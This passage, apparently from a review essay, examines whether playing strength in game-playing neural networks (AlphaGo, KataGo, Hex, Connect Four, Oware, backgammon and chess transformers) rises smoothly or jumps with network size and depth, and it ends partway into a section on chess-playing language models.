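The three networks differ only in width. The network alone gained 223 rating points over almost two doublings of size, or about 115 per doubling. The rate was roughly 90 points per doubling in the first step and 150 in the second. But in a match of 100 games, luck alone gives each rating a standard error of about 35 points, and three networks are too few to show whether the rate really rose. Neither step is large enough to suggest that an ability suddenly appeared.

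The wider networks had almost no advantage once the program used search. A wider network evaluates each position more accurately but takes longer, so the program examines fewer positions in the same time. DeepMind also had the 256-filter network evaluate each position in all eight orientations and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 57.0 percent and the network alone won 69 percent of its games, but each evaluation took 55 milliseconds. The full program with this network won only 5 percent of its games and was about 510 points worse than the match version.

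The same experiments also show whether knowing the previous moves helps a network play as much as it helps it predict moves, which Clark and Storkey had not tested. DeepMind trained a 192-filter network on 4 input grids that showed little more than the stones, and another on 12 grids that also showed how recently each stone had been played. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.7 percent, but wins against the match network rose only from 25 to 30 percent, a gain of 44 rating points. Widening the network from 192 to 256 filters added nearly three times as many rating points but only half a percentage point of accuracy. Including the earlier moves did not harm the network's play, which Clark and Storkey had feared, but it made accuracy a very poor guide to playing strength.

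### Policy, value and search in AlphaGo

DeepMind also improved the policy network without changing its structure. The network started with the weights it had learned from human games and played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The trained network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, a gain of at least 240 Elo points, which is slightly more than the gain from doubling the filters from 128 to 256. Without search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, where the 2014 network had won 11 percent.

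In the full program, each step of the search follows the moves that have scored best so far, with a bonus for moves the policy network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position $s$, it combines two estimates of the result:

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

Here $v(s)$ is the value network's estimate, $z$ is the result of one quick rollout to the end of the game, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The full program used $\lambda = 0.5$. DeepMind then removed components one at a time and rated each reduced version, with up to five seconds per move. When it removed the policy network, it used a simple pattern-based rule instead.

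| Search | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No | 1,517 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |

On this scale, GNU Go was rated 431 and Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tournament, was rated 1,929. The policy network alone was therefore much stronger than GNU Go but well below the best search programs. Adding search, the value network and rollouts raised its rating by 1,373 points.

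The gain from each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. Adding the policy network to search with rollouts alone raises the rating by 959 points, while adding the value network instead raises it by 620. Adding both raises it by 1,433, a little less than the sum. Starting from the policy network alone, search with rollouts adds 899 points, and the value network then adds another 474. Running the same program on 176 graphics processors instead of 8 raised its rating to 3,140.

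Each of these components produced a gain several times larger than widening the policy network did, so AlphaGo's total strength can't be used to measure the effect of network size.

### Residual connections

In 2017 DeepMind replaced the plain layers with residual blocks, a design from image recognition. Tristan Cazenave independently tried a variant of it in Go at about the same time. In a plain network, each layer passes on only its own output. A residual block has two convolutional layers and adds its input to their result. Leaving out a rescaling step, called batch normalisation, that follows each convolution, a block computes

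$$y = f\big(x + W_2 * f(W_1 * x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two sets of filters, $*$ is the operation of applying filters across the board, and $f$ replaces negative values with zero. If the filters in $W_2$ are close to zero, the block passes its input on almost unchanged. An extra block therefore need not disturb what the earlier layers have worked out. In training, corrections can also reach the early layers through the additions without passing through every filter on the way.

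In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used this design for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. They counted the single convolutional layer at the start as a block, so their 20-block network has 39 convolutional layers before the output layers, and their 40-block network has 79. Each of these layers has 256 filters. Calculating from the layer sizes gives about 23 million parameters for the smaller network and 46 million for the larger.

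To measure what the new design contributed, the team trained four versions on the same 2 million self-play games. Two used plain layers and two used residual blocks. In each pair, one had separate policy and value networks and the other had a single network with both outputs. Each version then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

The residual design raised the rating by more than 600 points. That figure already accounts for the bigger network's slower evaluations, because the thinking time was fixed. But the plain networks had 12 convolutional layers and the residual ones had 39, so the skip connections, the depth and the parameter count all changed together. To separate their effects, the team would have needed a 12-layer residual network and a 39-layer plain one. Tian and Zhu's results suggest that the 39-layer plain network might have done badly, which would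 mean that the skip connections allowed the extra depth to help. The comparison has no depths between 12 and 39, so it can't show whether the rating climbed steadily or jumped somewhere in that range.

Combining policy and value in one network added around another 600 rating points, although it roughly halved the number of parameters and slightly reduced move-prediction accuracy. Silver and colleagues attributed part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to training on both tasks, which led the network to learn features useful for both. Among the four programs, the change that reduced the total number of parameters therefore raised the rating about as much as the change that increased it.

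The deeper residual network also did better on human games, predicting 60.4 percent of the moves in KGS test games, compared with 55.9 percent for AlphaGo's 12-layer network. This gain of 4.5 percentage points is more than three times the gain from doubling the width of the plain network. Tian and Zhu saw a decline beyond 12 layers, whereas this deeper network improved, but the comparison again doesn't show how much of the gain is due to depth.

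### Twenty blocks and forty

AlphaGo Zero starts from random weights and plays against itself. For each move, the network guides a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network then guides the next round of search. A network trained this way benefits from those searches even when it later plays without search.

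The first run used a network with 20 blocks and lasted three days. After 36 hours, its search-based player overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it won a match against that version 100 to 0. Silver and colleagues described the progress as smooth. The player went from random moves to superhuman play while the network kept the same number of layers and weights, so training alone can add thousands of rating points.

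However, the network learned many standard corner sequences at different hours of training, and it mastered ladders much later than the team expected, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. An observer testing only for ladders might have reported a sudden new ability while the network's overall rating rose smoothly. That change would have come with training time, so it would not have been evidence of a critical depth.

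The second run used a 40-block network, twice as deep as the first, and reached a rating of 5,185. It also lasted 40 days instead of three, produced 29 million games instead of 4.9 million, and made 4.4 times as many training updates. The team retuned the search as well. They gave no rating for a 20-block network trained for 40 days, or for the 40-block network after three, so their results cannot separate the effect of depth from that of training time. Two depths are also too few to show whether ability rises suddenly or gradually.

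The 40-block network was rated 3,055 when it played without search. Search added 2,130 points, more than the gap between GNU Go and Crazy Stone in the earlier tournament. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the distributed AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. AlphaGo's policy network alone had been rated 1,517, on a scale that Silver and colleagues used to anchor their own ratings. Networks without search had gained roughly 1,500 points in two years, through some mix of residual blocks, greater depth, longer training and learning from search instead of human games.

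### KataGo's growing networks

KataGo, an open-source program that also learns from self-play, has been trained at more network sizes. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) started with a small network to save computation and trained the next size on the same games until it overtook the smaller one. Wu modelled the computation needed to evaluate a position as $bc^2$, where $b$ is the number of blocks and $c$ the number of filters, which he calls channels. An ordinary block has two layers of 3 × 3 filters and so holds about $18c^2$ weights, which means the parameter count also grows in proportion to $bc^2$.

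| Blocks | Channels | Approximate parameters | Relative cost per evaluation | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | 1.0 million | 1 | start |
| 10 | 128 | 2.9 million | 3 | day 0.75 |
| 15 | 192 | 10.0 million | 10 | day 1.75 |
| 20 | 256 | 23.6 million | 24 | day 7.5 |

Each larger network was both deeper and wider than the last, so the series cannot isolate the effect of depth. The schedule also obscures differences between sizes. A new network had to win at least half of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it, and Wu normally switched to a larger network once it had begun to outperform the smaller one. The two networks therefore have nearly the same rating at the switch, even if the larger one would end up hundreds of points stronger after further training.

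In one shorter test run, but in none of the others, Wu saw "a large jump in strength" when the network grew. This run searched 600 positions for every move instead of mixing thorough searches with quick ones, so it produced fewer games to learn from. Wu suspected that the smaller network had memorised too much of its limited early data and never reached its proper strength, which made the larger network's gain over it unusually big. If so, the jump followed an increase in size but came from the smaller network's poor training, and it would not reappear with better training.

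Networks of similar final size also differed widely in how much computation they needed for training. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of DeepMind's method, used a network about the same size as KataGo's largest. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against it, a small lead of about 69 Elo points, after roughly one fiftieth of the self-play computation. KataGo needed less computation because of better training methods and some Go-specific help.

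Wu measured what each improvement contributed by leaving them out one at a time in two-day tests. With equal computation for self-play, the main run had a rating of 1,329. The rating was 1,139 without training the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point, and 1,153 without global pooling, a step that summarises the whole board and feeds the result back to every point.

The pooling result bears on whether networks improve suddenly once they can use information from the whole board. KataGo's 10-block network starts with 5 × 5 filters and then applies twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters, which gives it a reach of 22 points in each direction, enough to cover the 19 × 19 board from any point. Pooling still added about 176 Elo by the end of the two days. Its benefit was very small early in training and grew over time. A network that can reach the whole board therefore does not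 necessarily use distant information well, and this one learned to do so gradually.

### The newest networks

KataGo's next major run overtook the 2019 run in 12 to 14 days, compared with the 19 days the 2019 run took, which the KataGo project attributes to better training. After five months it was more than 700 points stronger. The current public run began in November 2020 on volunteers' computers and had produced 106 million training games by mid-November 2026, about 25 times as many as the 2019 run. Newer networks have had far more games to learn from and also have different designs.

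According to the KataGo project, its training run switched to a 60-block network for self-play in January 2022. A year later, a network with 18 nested blocks, each containing smaller blocks, was about as strong and expected to run faster. A 28-block nested network followed in 2024. It was about as slow as the 60-block networks, but in users' tests it was stronger than the 18-block ones even with equal thinking time. Larger networks were therefore still improving play, though block counts from the older and newer designs are not directly comparable.

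The 2026 releases changed even more things at once. In March the project added a 28-block network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. KataGo's developers report in the notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) that one new optimizer, Muon, trains much faster than those they used before. A network with 40 nested blocks and 768 channels followed in April. In August the project moved to transformers, in which a layer can combine information from any points on the board. By mid-November its newest network, a transformer labelled as having 11 blocks and 768 channels, was also its strongest reliably rated one.

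The transformer's 11 layers cannot be compared directly with the 40 or 60 of convolutional networks, because a transformer block does different work from a convolutional one. The KataGo project rates networks at an equal number of visits, meaning positions examined in the search, which favours large, slow networks. It estimates that doubling a program's speed adds 150 to 250 rating points. A network with twice as many blocks that takes twice as long per position must gain about that much at equal visits to match the smaller network at equal time. The published ratings could therefore rise steadily even during a stretch in which larger networks brought no practical gain.

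The ratings also come only from games between KataGo networks, so the project warns that they may be mildly inflated. Even the transformers' ratings may understate what networks of their size can do. In September the developers found signs that training problems were holding the transformers back, and began experimenting with fixes.

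## Hex, Connect Four and other small board games

Training a strong Go network takes so much compute that the Go projects compared only a few sizes under equal conditions. Small board games need so little that one researcher can train hundreds of networks. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) did this for Hex with about 500 hours of training on consumer graphics cards, and looked specifically for sudden gains.

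### About 200 Hex players

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on all of them, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each player was.

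Jones trained the networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the AlphaGo Zero method to other games. The networks ranged from one layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, increasing in powers of two, with smaller maximums on the smaller boards. The layers were fully connected, so even a one-layer network could combine information from the whole board, unlike a shallow convolutional Go network. Each network played with a small tree search of 64 positions per move. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at intervals during training and rated them from about 700 million games.

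For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any copy had reached with a given amount of training computation. A "spike" in this curve might have meant that the networks had found some key insight. Jones found none. Every curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line and levels off at perfect play. On the climb, the best rating $R$ on a board with sides of length $b$ is

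$$R = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Ten times as much computation therefore adds about 500 points. Setting $R = 0$ gives the computation needed for perfect play:

$$\log_{10} C = \frac{430\,b + 4400}{510}$$

Each step in board size multiplies this amount by $10^{430/510}$, or about 7. Jones could also predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones, and the predictions improved as the fit included more boards. This is good evidence of regularity, though for bigger boards rather than bigger networks.

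Jones noted that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games, as it would in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with $n$ draws beats one with $m$ draws with probability $n/(n+m)$, which is two thirds when $n$ is twice $m$. In this lottery, strength is proportional to computation, so a tenfold increase adds exactly 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses the same 400 points per tenfold increase as the baseline for making more independent attempts at a task. Strength rises somewhat faster in Hex, where doubling the computation wins about 71 percent of games. Jones thought the resemblance to the lottery might be a coincidence, but if Hex players do improve roughly that way, by adding to a pool of strategies and picking the best,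 there is no reason to expect sudden jumps in strength.

### The flat stretch before progress

The flat part of the curve is the most likely source of a false jump. The table gives the ratings that Jones's fitted curve implies for the 9 × 9 board and each player's expected score against a perfect opponent.

| Training operations | Rating relative to perfect play | Gain over the row above | Expected score against perfect play |
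|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ | −1,860 | | 0.002% |
| $10^{12}$ | −1,860 | 0 | 0.002% |
| $10^{13}$ | −1,640 | 220 | 0.008% |
| $10^{14}$ | −1,130 | 510 | 0.15% |
| $10^{15}$ | −620 | 510 | 2.7% |
| $10^{16}$ | −110 | 510 | 35% |
| $10^{17}$ | 0 | 110 | 50% |

A researcher who tested only the first two players would conclude that extra computation doesn't help. If the researcher tested only the players at $10^{12}$ and $10^{14}$ operations, the weaker one would play at random and the stronger one would beat it in more than 98 percent of games, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. If the researcher measured only wins against perfect play, the jump would seem to come later, between $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$ operations.

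The rating still goes from flat to rising steadily where the climb begins, but the data do not show how sharp this change is. Jones chose a formula with a corner in it because its parameters are easy to interpret, and a smooth S-shaped curve fitted the results equally well. The flat stretch could also reflect too little training rather than networks that were too small, because computation here depends on both network size and training time, and even a large network can play at random early in its training.

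Jones writes that the computation needed to rise above random play grows fourfold with each step in board size. The fitted parameters imply only about a doubling, because they place random play at $-270\,b + 570$, and $10^{(430-270)/510}$ is about 2.1. On either figure, the computation needed to rise above random play grows more slowly than the computation needed for perfect play, so the gap between them widens on bigger boards. According to the fitted curves, perfect play takes about 3 times as much computation as rising above random play on a 3 × 3 board, and more than 4,000 times as much on a 9 × 9 board. A researcher who increased computation tenfold at a time could therefore seem to see the small board mastered in one jump, but would see gradual progress on the large one.

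### Whether depth mattered in Hex

Jones's curves could miss a critical depth because they show only the best player at each level of computation. If every one-layer network stopped improving early and every two-layer network went on to play well, the curve would pass from one kind to the other and might stay smooth. Looking for a threshold would require comparing networks of different depths at the same width, which the paper does not do.

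A network with two layers of 512 units, plus an input and an output layer, reached perfect play on the 9 × 9 board with about 500,000 parameters, which suggests that great depth was unnecessary. However, it also used tree search, which can make up for a weaker network. Jones found that about 15 times more search during play could replace 10 times more training.

The smooth curves do not seem to be a product of the rating method. Jones worried that the results might depend on which players were in the pool, so he also rated every player by its games against a single top player. The resulting curves were noisier and somewhat steeper, rising 600 points per tenfold increase in computation, but had the same shape.

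### Strength as a power of network size

Neumann and Gros separated the effects of network size and training time. They tested Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, and Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and must rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. Their networks had three hidden layers between the input and each output, with 4 to 256 units per layer, or roughly 600 to 230,000 parameters for Connect Four. They trained six networks of each size from different seeds until more training would have added little.

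In Connect Four and Pentago, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count $N$. Playing strength $\gamma$ therefore grew as a power of $N$, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The exponents are almost the same even though a Pentago player can have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player has at most seven.

The exponent determines how often a larger network should win. If network A has twice as many parameters as network B, then

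$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_B} = 2^{0.88} \approx 1.84, \qquad E_A = \frac{1.84}{1.84 + 1} \approx 0.65$$

so A should score about 65 percent. In rating points, a doubling is worth $400 \times 0.88 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 106. After four doublings the ratio of strengths is $1.84^4$, or about 11.5, so steady gains alone would give the larger network a score of 92 percent.

This result concerns width alone, so it can't rule out a critical depth. Neumann and Gros relied on research on language models, where the balance of depth and width had made little difference once a network had at least two layers. They did not check whether the same holds for board games.

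The straight-line trends cannot continue past perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros left the largest networks out of the fit because those networks were within 10 points of a perfect solver. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that strength may have no such ceiling in games where nobody knows the best strategy, although the win rate against any fixed opponent cannot exceed 100 percent.

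A larger network also needs enough training before it outperforms a smaller one. When Neumann and Gros rated their networks earlier in training, the lines were already straight but less steep. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a chess run in which a larger network regained the strength of the smaller one it grew from but didn't overtake it in the training available, so a comparison at that point would have shown no benefit from size. Thinking time matters too, as it did for AlphaGo. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four networks the same computation per move, increasing network size stopped helping beyond a certain size.

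To test whether the pool of players had produced the straight line, they rated the Connect Four networks only from games against versions of a perfect solver weakened to various degrees. The exponent barely changed. They also measured the networks' errors directly, on positions labelled by the solver. Errors in predicting the winner hardly depended on network size, and errors in choosing moves fell only a little as size increased. Both measures are continuous, but neither would have predicted how much stronger the larger networks were. Replacing a win rate with a smoother score therefore helps only if the new score tracks the ability in question.

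The best Connect Four and Pentago players gained about 220 points from a tenfold increase in computation, less than half the gain Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might be due to the different games or to Jones having increased depth along with width. Tuning may also have mattered, because they avoided tuning their training settings, whereas Jones had adapted the method to small networks.

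A rating can rise smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, as happened with ladders in AlphaGo Zero. Researchers can look for such jumps in solved games. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) used perfect solvers for Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex to count how often a player gives up a won position. They compared training methods, not network sizes, but the same count across a range of sizes would show whether particular mistakes disappear suddenly.

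### When larger networks got worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on checkers and on Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings at first rose in a straight line with network size, as before, but abruptly began to fall beyond a certain size. The networks had not reached perfect play, since other Oware networks with different training settings became stronger.

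Performance dropped suddenly with size, so this result doesn't support the theory that larger networks suddenly gain abilities. A forecaster who fitted a line to the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that the largest would be the strongest.

The two researchers had seen the reversal in Oware in earlier work. At the time, they suspected it came from how the program represented the board, as counts of seeds instead of zeros and ones. They had seen the same failure in a toy game, where they fixed it by requiring each new network to beat the current one before replacing it. They later attributed the reversal to which positions a network encounters most often.

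In Connect Four and Pentago, the most frequent positions are openings, because every game starts from an empty board and then branches into so many possibilities that later positions rarely recur. In Oware and checkers, captures leave few pieces on the board, and few pieces allow few arrangements, so many games end in the same positions. Two kings can be arranged on a checkers board in only 992 ways. In the Oware training games, the 100 most common positions were all openings, but from about the 164th onwards, more than 80 percent came from the end of the game.

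Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks judged these late positions better but the openings worse. This is a drawback because a tree search can work out most endings without the network, while good opening play depends on it. The largest network's errors on early positions fell at first, levelled off and then rose towards the end of training, while its errors on late positions kept falling.

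They suggest that the cause is a difference in how stable the right answers are. As the players improve, the likely winner from an opening position changes, so the network has to keep revising what it has learned. Near the end of a game, the winner is usually already decided, so the right answer stays the same. A large network can learn great numbers of these stable endings, and might get stuck with weights that suit them at the expense of the openings. A small network has room for little besides the openings, so it avoids this problem.

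The explanation fits the errors measured in Oware but isn't established. Removing all the late positions from the training data did not stop the reversal, which suggests that those positions are not the whole cause. In checkers, late positions become common more gradually, and Neumann and Gros could not show their effect as clearly.

### Are skills learned in order of frequency?

Neumann and Gros used the same networks to test an idea from language model research that a network learns separate skills one by one, starting with those it needs most often, and that a larger network can learn more of them. They treated each board position as a rough proxy for a skill.

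Several results are consistent with the idea. A position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that also holds for words in a language. The Connect Four networks made their smallest errors on the most frequent positions, and larger networks made smaller errors. Difficulty can't explain why errors were smallest on frequent positions, because these positions come early in the game, when the most possibilities lie ahead, and a conventional solver takes far longer to evaluate them than the rare ones.

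The researchers also changed the mix of positions by varying how randomly the players chose moves. Within a range where this did not make the moves worse, the exponent relating strength to size changed along with the pattern of how often positions occurred.

Other results do not fit the theory. If a network either has a skill or lacks it, its errors should stay low for positions down to some frequency rank and then rise sharply. In Connect Four they rose smoothly. Neumann and Gros think this is because what a network learns from one position often helps with another, so positions are not independent skills. The two exponents also did not have the simple linear relation that the theory predicts for language models. The forgetting in Oware is the most serious conflict. According to the theory, a larger network adds rarer skills to the common ones it already has, but the large Oware networks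 learned the endings and became worse at the more frequent openings.

### Predictions tested on larger networks

Most of these studies fitted a line after seeing all the results. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made predictions about larger training runs before carrying out those runs. They used two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To adapt the Elo rating to these games, they had two players attempt the same level separately and counted the higher score as a win. They varied the width of the networks and kept the depth fixed.

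They fitted straight lines to runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations. At ten times as many operations, the predicted ratings were within 45 points of the best measured ratings. At a hundred times as many, both predictions were about 80 points too high, so there was no late surge in ability. The games' ordinary scores were much harder to extrapolate, and in Craftax the scores did not follow a straight line even over the fitted runs.

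Craftax also had a temporary reversal. The larger of two networks was better at $10^{14}$ operations, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$. In the middle of this range, the players learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward, and stopped fighting enemies, which they had learned earlier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network did better because it could play more of the game with the same computation. Players of both sizes had rarely entered the dungeon at $10^{14}$ operations. They later learned to do so quickly, but this seems to have been triggered by more training rather than a larger network.

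### Adding layers in backgammon

Unlike the other studies, *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) tests a series of networks with different numbers of layers. The networks learned backgammon by playing against themselves. To choose a move, the program uses the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead. Each network played 10 million games against the four-layer version. The results below are for games with the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes.

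| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters | Points won per 1,000 games | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 103,000 | −158 | |
| 2 | 512, 512 | 366,000 | −25 | 133 |
| 3 | 512, 512, 256 | 497,000 | −5 | 20 |
| 4 | 512, 512, 256, 256 | 563,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 512, 512, 256, 256, 256 | 629,000 | +5 | 5 |

The second layer brought nearly seven times the gain of the third, but it also multiplied the parameters by 3.6, far more than any later layer did. Per doubling of parameters, the gains fall more gradually, from about 73 points for the second layer to 45 for the third and roughly 30 for each of the last two. A single layer of about 1,800 units would have had as many parameters as the two-layer network, so testing one would have shown how much of the gain came from depth. Strehl also trained the networks with one to three layers on fixed schedules and stopped before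 they had finished improving, so the table probably understates their strength.

Widening the first layer of the five-layer network from 512 to 768 units added 182,000 parameters and about 3 points. Adding a sixth layer to the widened network gained about 3 more points with only 66,000 more parameters. Extra depth may have improved the network more per parameter than extra width, but each result has a margin of error of about 2 points.

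The one-layer network was weaker than the others but still competent, so two layers are not a critical depth for backgammon. GNU Backgammon, a standard free program whose networks have one hidden layer, lost 85 points per 1,000 games to the four-layer network when neither looked ahead. The one-layer network lost about twice as much, roughly 160 points per 1,000 games.

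## Chess networks that play without search

In the depth comparisons so far, the deeper networks also had more parameters. In a chess study, Google DeepMind researchers kept the parameter count constant by making the deeper networks narrower. They also claim that strong chess play appears only at sufficient scale, and we can check this against their results.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish, the leading search-based chess program. A transformer splits its input into tokens. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, in proportions that the network computes for each input. Here the tokens are the 77 characters of a written chess position, plus one token for a possible move.

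The researchers took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion examples. The network learned to predict which of 128 ranges contained Stockfish's estimate. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value, without examining any replies.

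### Three sizes and a claim about scale

Ruoss and colleagues trained three main networks and rated them in a tournament. They published two versions of the paper, with somewhat different figures. For *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later ran their own tournament with the same three networks. All these ratings fix the largest network at 2,299, so only the gaps between networks are meaningful.

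| Parameters | Layers | Width | Rating, first version | Rating, revised version | Rating, 2026 tournament | Puzzles solved, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2,007 | 2,025 | 2,044 | 85.5% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2,224 | 2,259 | 2,257 | 92.1% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2,299 | 2,299 | 2,299 | 93.5% |

The first step quadrupled only the width, which multiplied the parameters by about 15 and added 213 to 234 rating points, or 54 to 60 per doubling of size. The second step doubled only the depth, which doubled the size and added 40 to 75 points, depending on the tournament. Extrapolating the gain per doubling between the two smaller networks in the revised version would have given a rating of about 2,318 for the largest, 19 points too high.

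Ruoss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strong chess capabilities "only emerge at sufficient dataset and model scale". The three main networks show no such threshold. Even the smallest was about 150 points stronger than AlphaZero's value network, which has three times as many parameters and chose its moves in a similar way. If strong play begins at a particular size, that size is below 9 million parameters.

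The claim rests more on a second experiment, in which the researchers trained networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. Puzzle accuracy generally rose with both size and data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. With more games the problem went away. So a large network needs plenty of data to benefit from its size, which is a much weaker claim than that abilities emerge suddenly. "Emerge" seems to describe the difference between the two ends of a range, as "qualitative jump" did in the 2014 Go paper.

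Whether the network plays at the "grandmaster" level claimed in the paper's title also depends on its opponents. The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that ratings in the two player pools are poorly matched, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely than humans do.

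### The same parameter count at different depths

The depth test used networks of about 9 million parameters, trained on 1 million games and tested on 1,000 puzzles. The two versions of the paper report very different results.

| Layers | Puzzles solved, first version | Puzzles solved, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 81.3% |
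| 32 | not tested | 79.5% |

In the revised figures, accuracy nearly doubles between 4 and 8 layers and then stays flat. Seen alone, these figures might suggest a critical depth, but the 4-layer network scored 14 points lower than the 2-layer one, which a shortage of layers can't explain. Luck in the choice of puzzles can't explain the drop either, since the difference has a standard error of only about 2 points.

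With the parameter count fixed, a network with fewer layers has to be wider. As in the Go networks, the weights in a layer grow roughly with the square of its width, so a network with half as many layers can be about 1.4 times as wide. Ruoss and colleagues adjusted both the main width and the relative width of a step inside each layer. The networks in the table therefore differ in shape as well as depth, and some shapes may suit the training settings better than others.

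All-or-nothing scoring enlarges the step, because a network solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. Suppose that every puzzle takes three moves and the network has the same chance of finding each. Solving 40.5 percent of puzzles then takes a 74 percent success rate per move, and solving 79.5 percent takes 93 percent, so the 39-point step shrinks to 19 points. On ordinary positions, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice rose from 44.3 to 60.7 percent between 4 and 8 layers, which is a smaller step but still a big one. In the first version, going from 2 layers to 16 added only 8 points on the same measure.

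The strongest reason to doubt the jump is that the 4-layer network in the first version solved 76.2 percent of the puzzles, which fits a curve that rises quickly and levels off. The two 4-layer results differ by 36 points, almost as much as the supposed jump, and depth can't explain the difference because both networks had four layers. The researchers may have chosen different widths or settings, or one training run may have gone badly. The appendix doesn't give the number of training runs, and the only error bars are for the tournament ratings. Training several 4-layer networks from different seeds would probably settle whether the jump is real.

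Puzzle accuracy can also change this much for reasons unrelated to the network's shape. In another test, Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions in proportion to how often they occur in real games, instead of counting each distinct position once. Accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent.

In both versions, 8 layers are better than 2 at the same parameter count, by 19 points in one and 25 in the other, and further layers add almost nothing. This is decent evidence that some depth is useful in itself, but poor evidence for a depth threshold.

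Even a real jump in puzzle accuracy would not necessarily mean a jump in playing strength. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a 6-million-parameter network that was rated about 100 points above the smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues but solved only 65.3 percent of the puzzles, while the Ruoss network solved 85.5 percent. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one way of fine-tuning a chess network raised its puzzle accuracy by about a point but did not change its rating.

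### A depth test with and without looking ahead

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on Stockfish's choices and varied the number of layers. They compared a network that predicts only the next move with one that also predicts the moves and positions that follow. The second starts from blanks and fills them in over 20 passes through the network. The figures show how often each network picked Stockfish's move after training on 100,000 games.

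| Layers | Next move only | Next move and what follows | Gain over the row above, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 11.3% | |
| 2 | 35.4% | 31.3% | 20.0 points |
| 4 | 36.9% | 42.6% | 11.3 points |
| 8 | 36.6% | 48.7% | 6.1 points |
| 16 | 35.0% | 51.9% | 3.2 points |

Neither network shows a step between 4 and 8 layers. The first stops improving at about four layers. The second keeps improving, but each doubling of depth brings a little over half the gain of the one before. Extrapolating this pattern from the first three results gives 49.0 and 52.6 percent for the last two, close to the observed 48.7 and 51.9. The large gain from one layer to two could be mistaken for a critical depth if taken alone.

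The networks that had to predict the future gained far more from extra layers than those that only copied a move. The number of layers a network needs therefore depends on what it has to compute, even within one game. Ye and colleagues do not seem to have made their deeper networks narrower, so part of the gain may come from the larger number of parameters.

### Chess from written game records

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gave networks even less help, training them to predict the next character in the written record of a game without giving them the rules. He trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both were 512 units wide.

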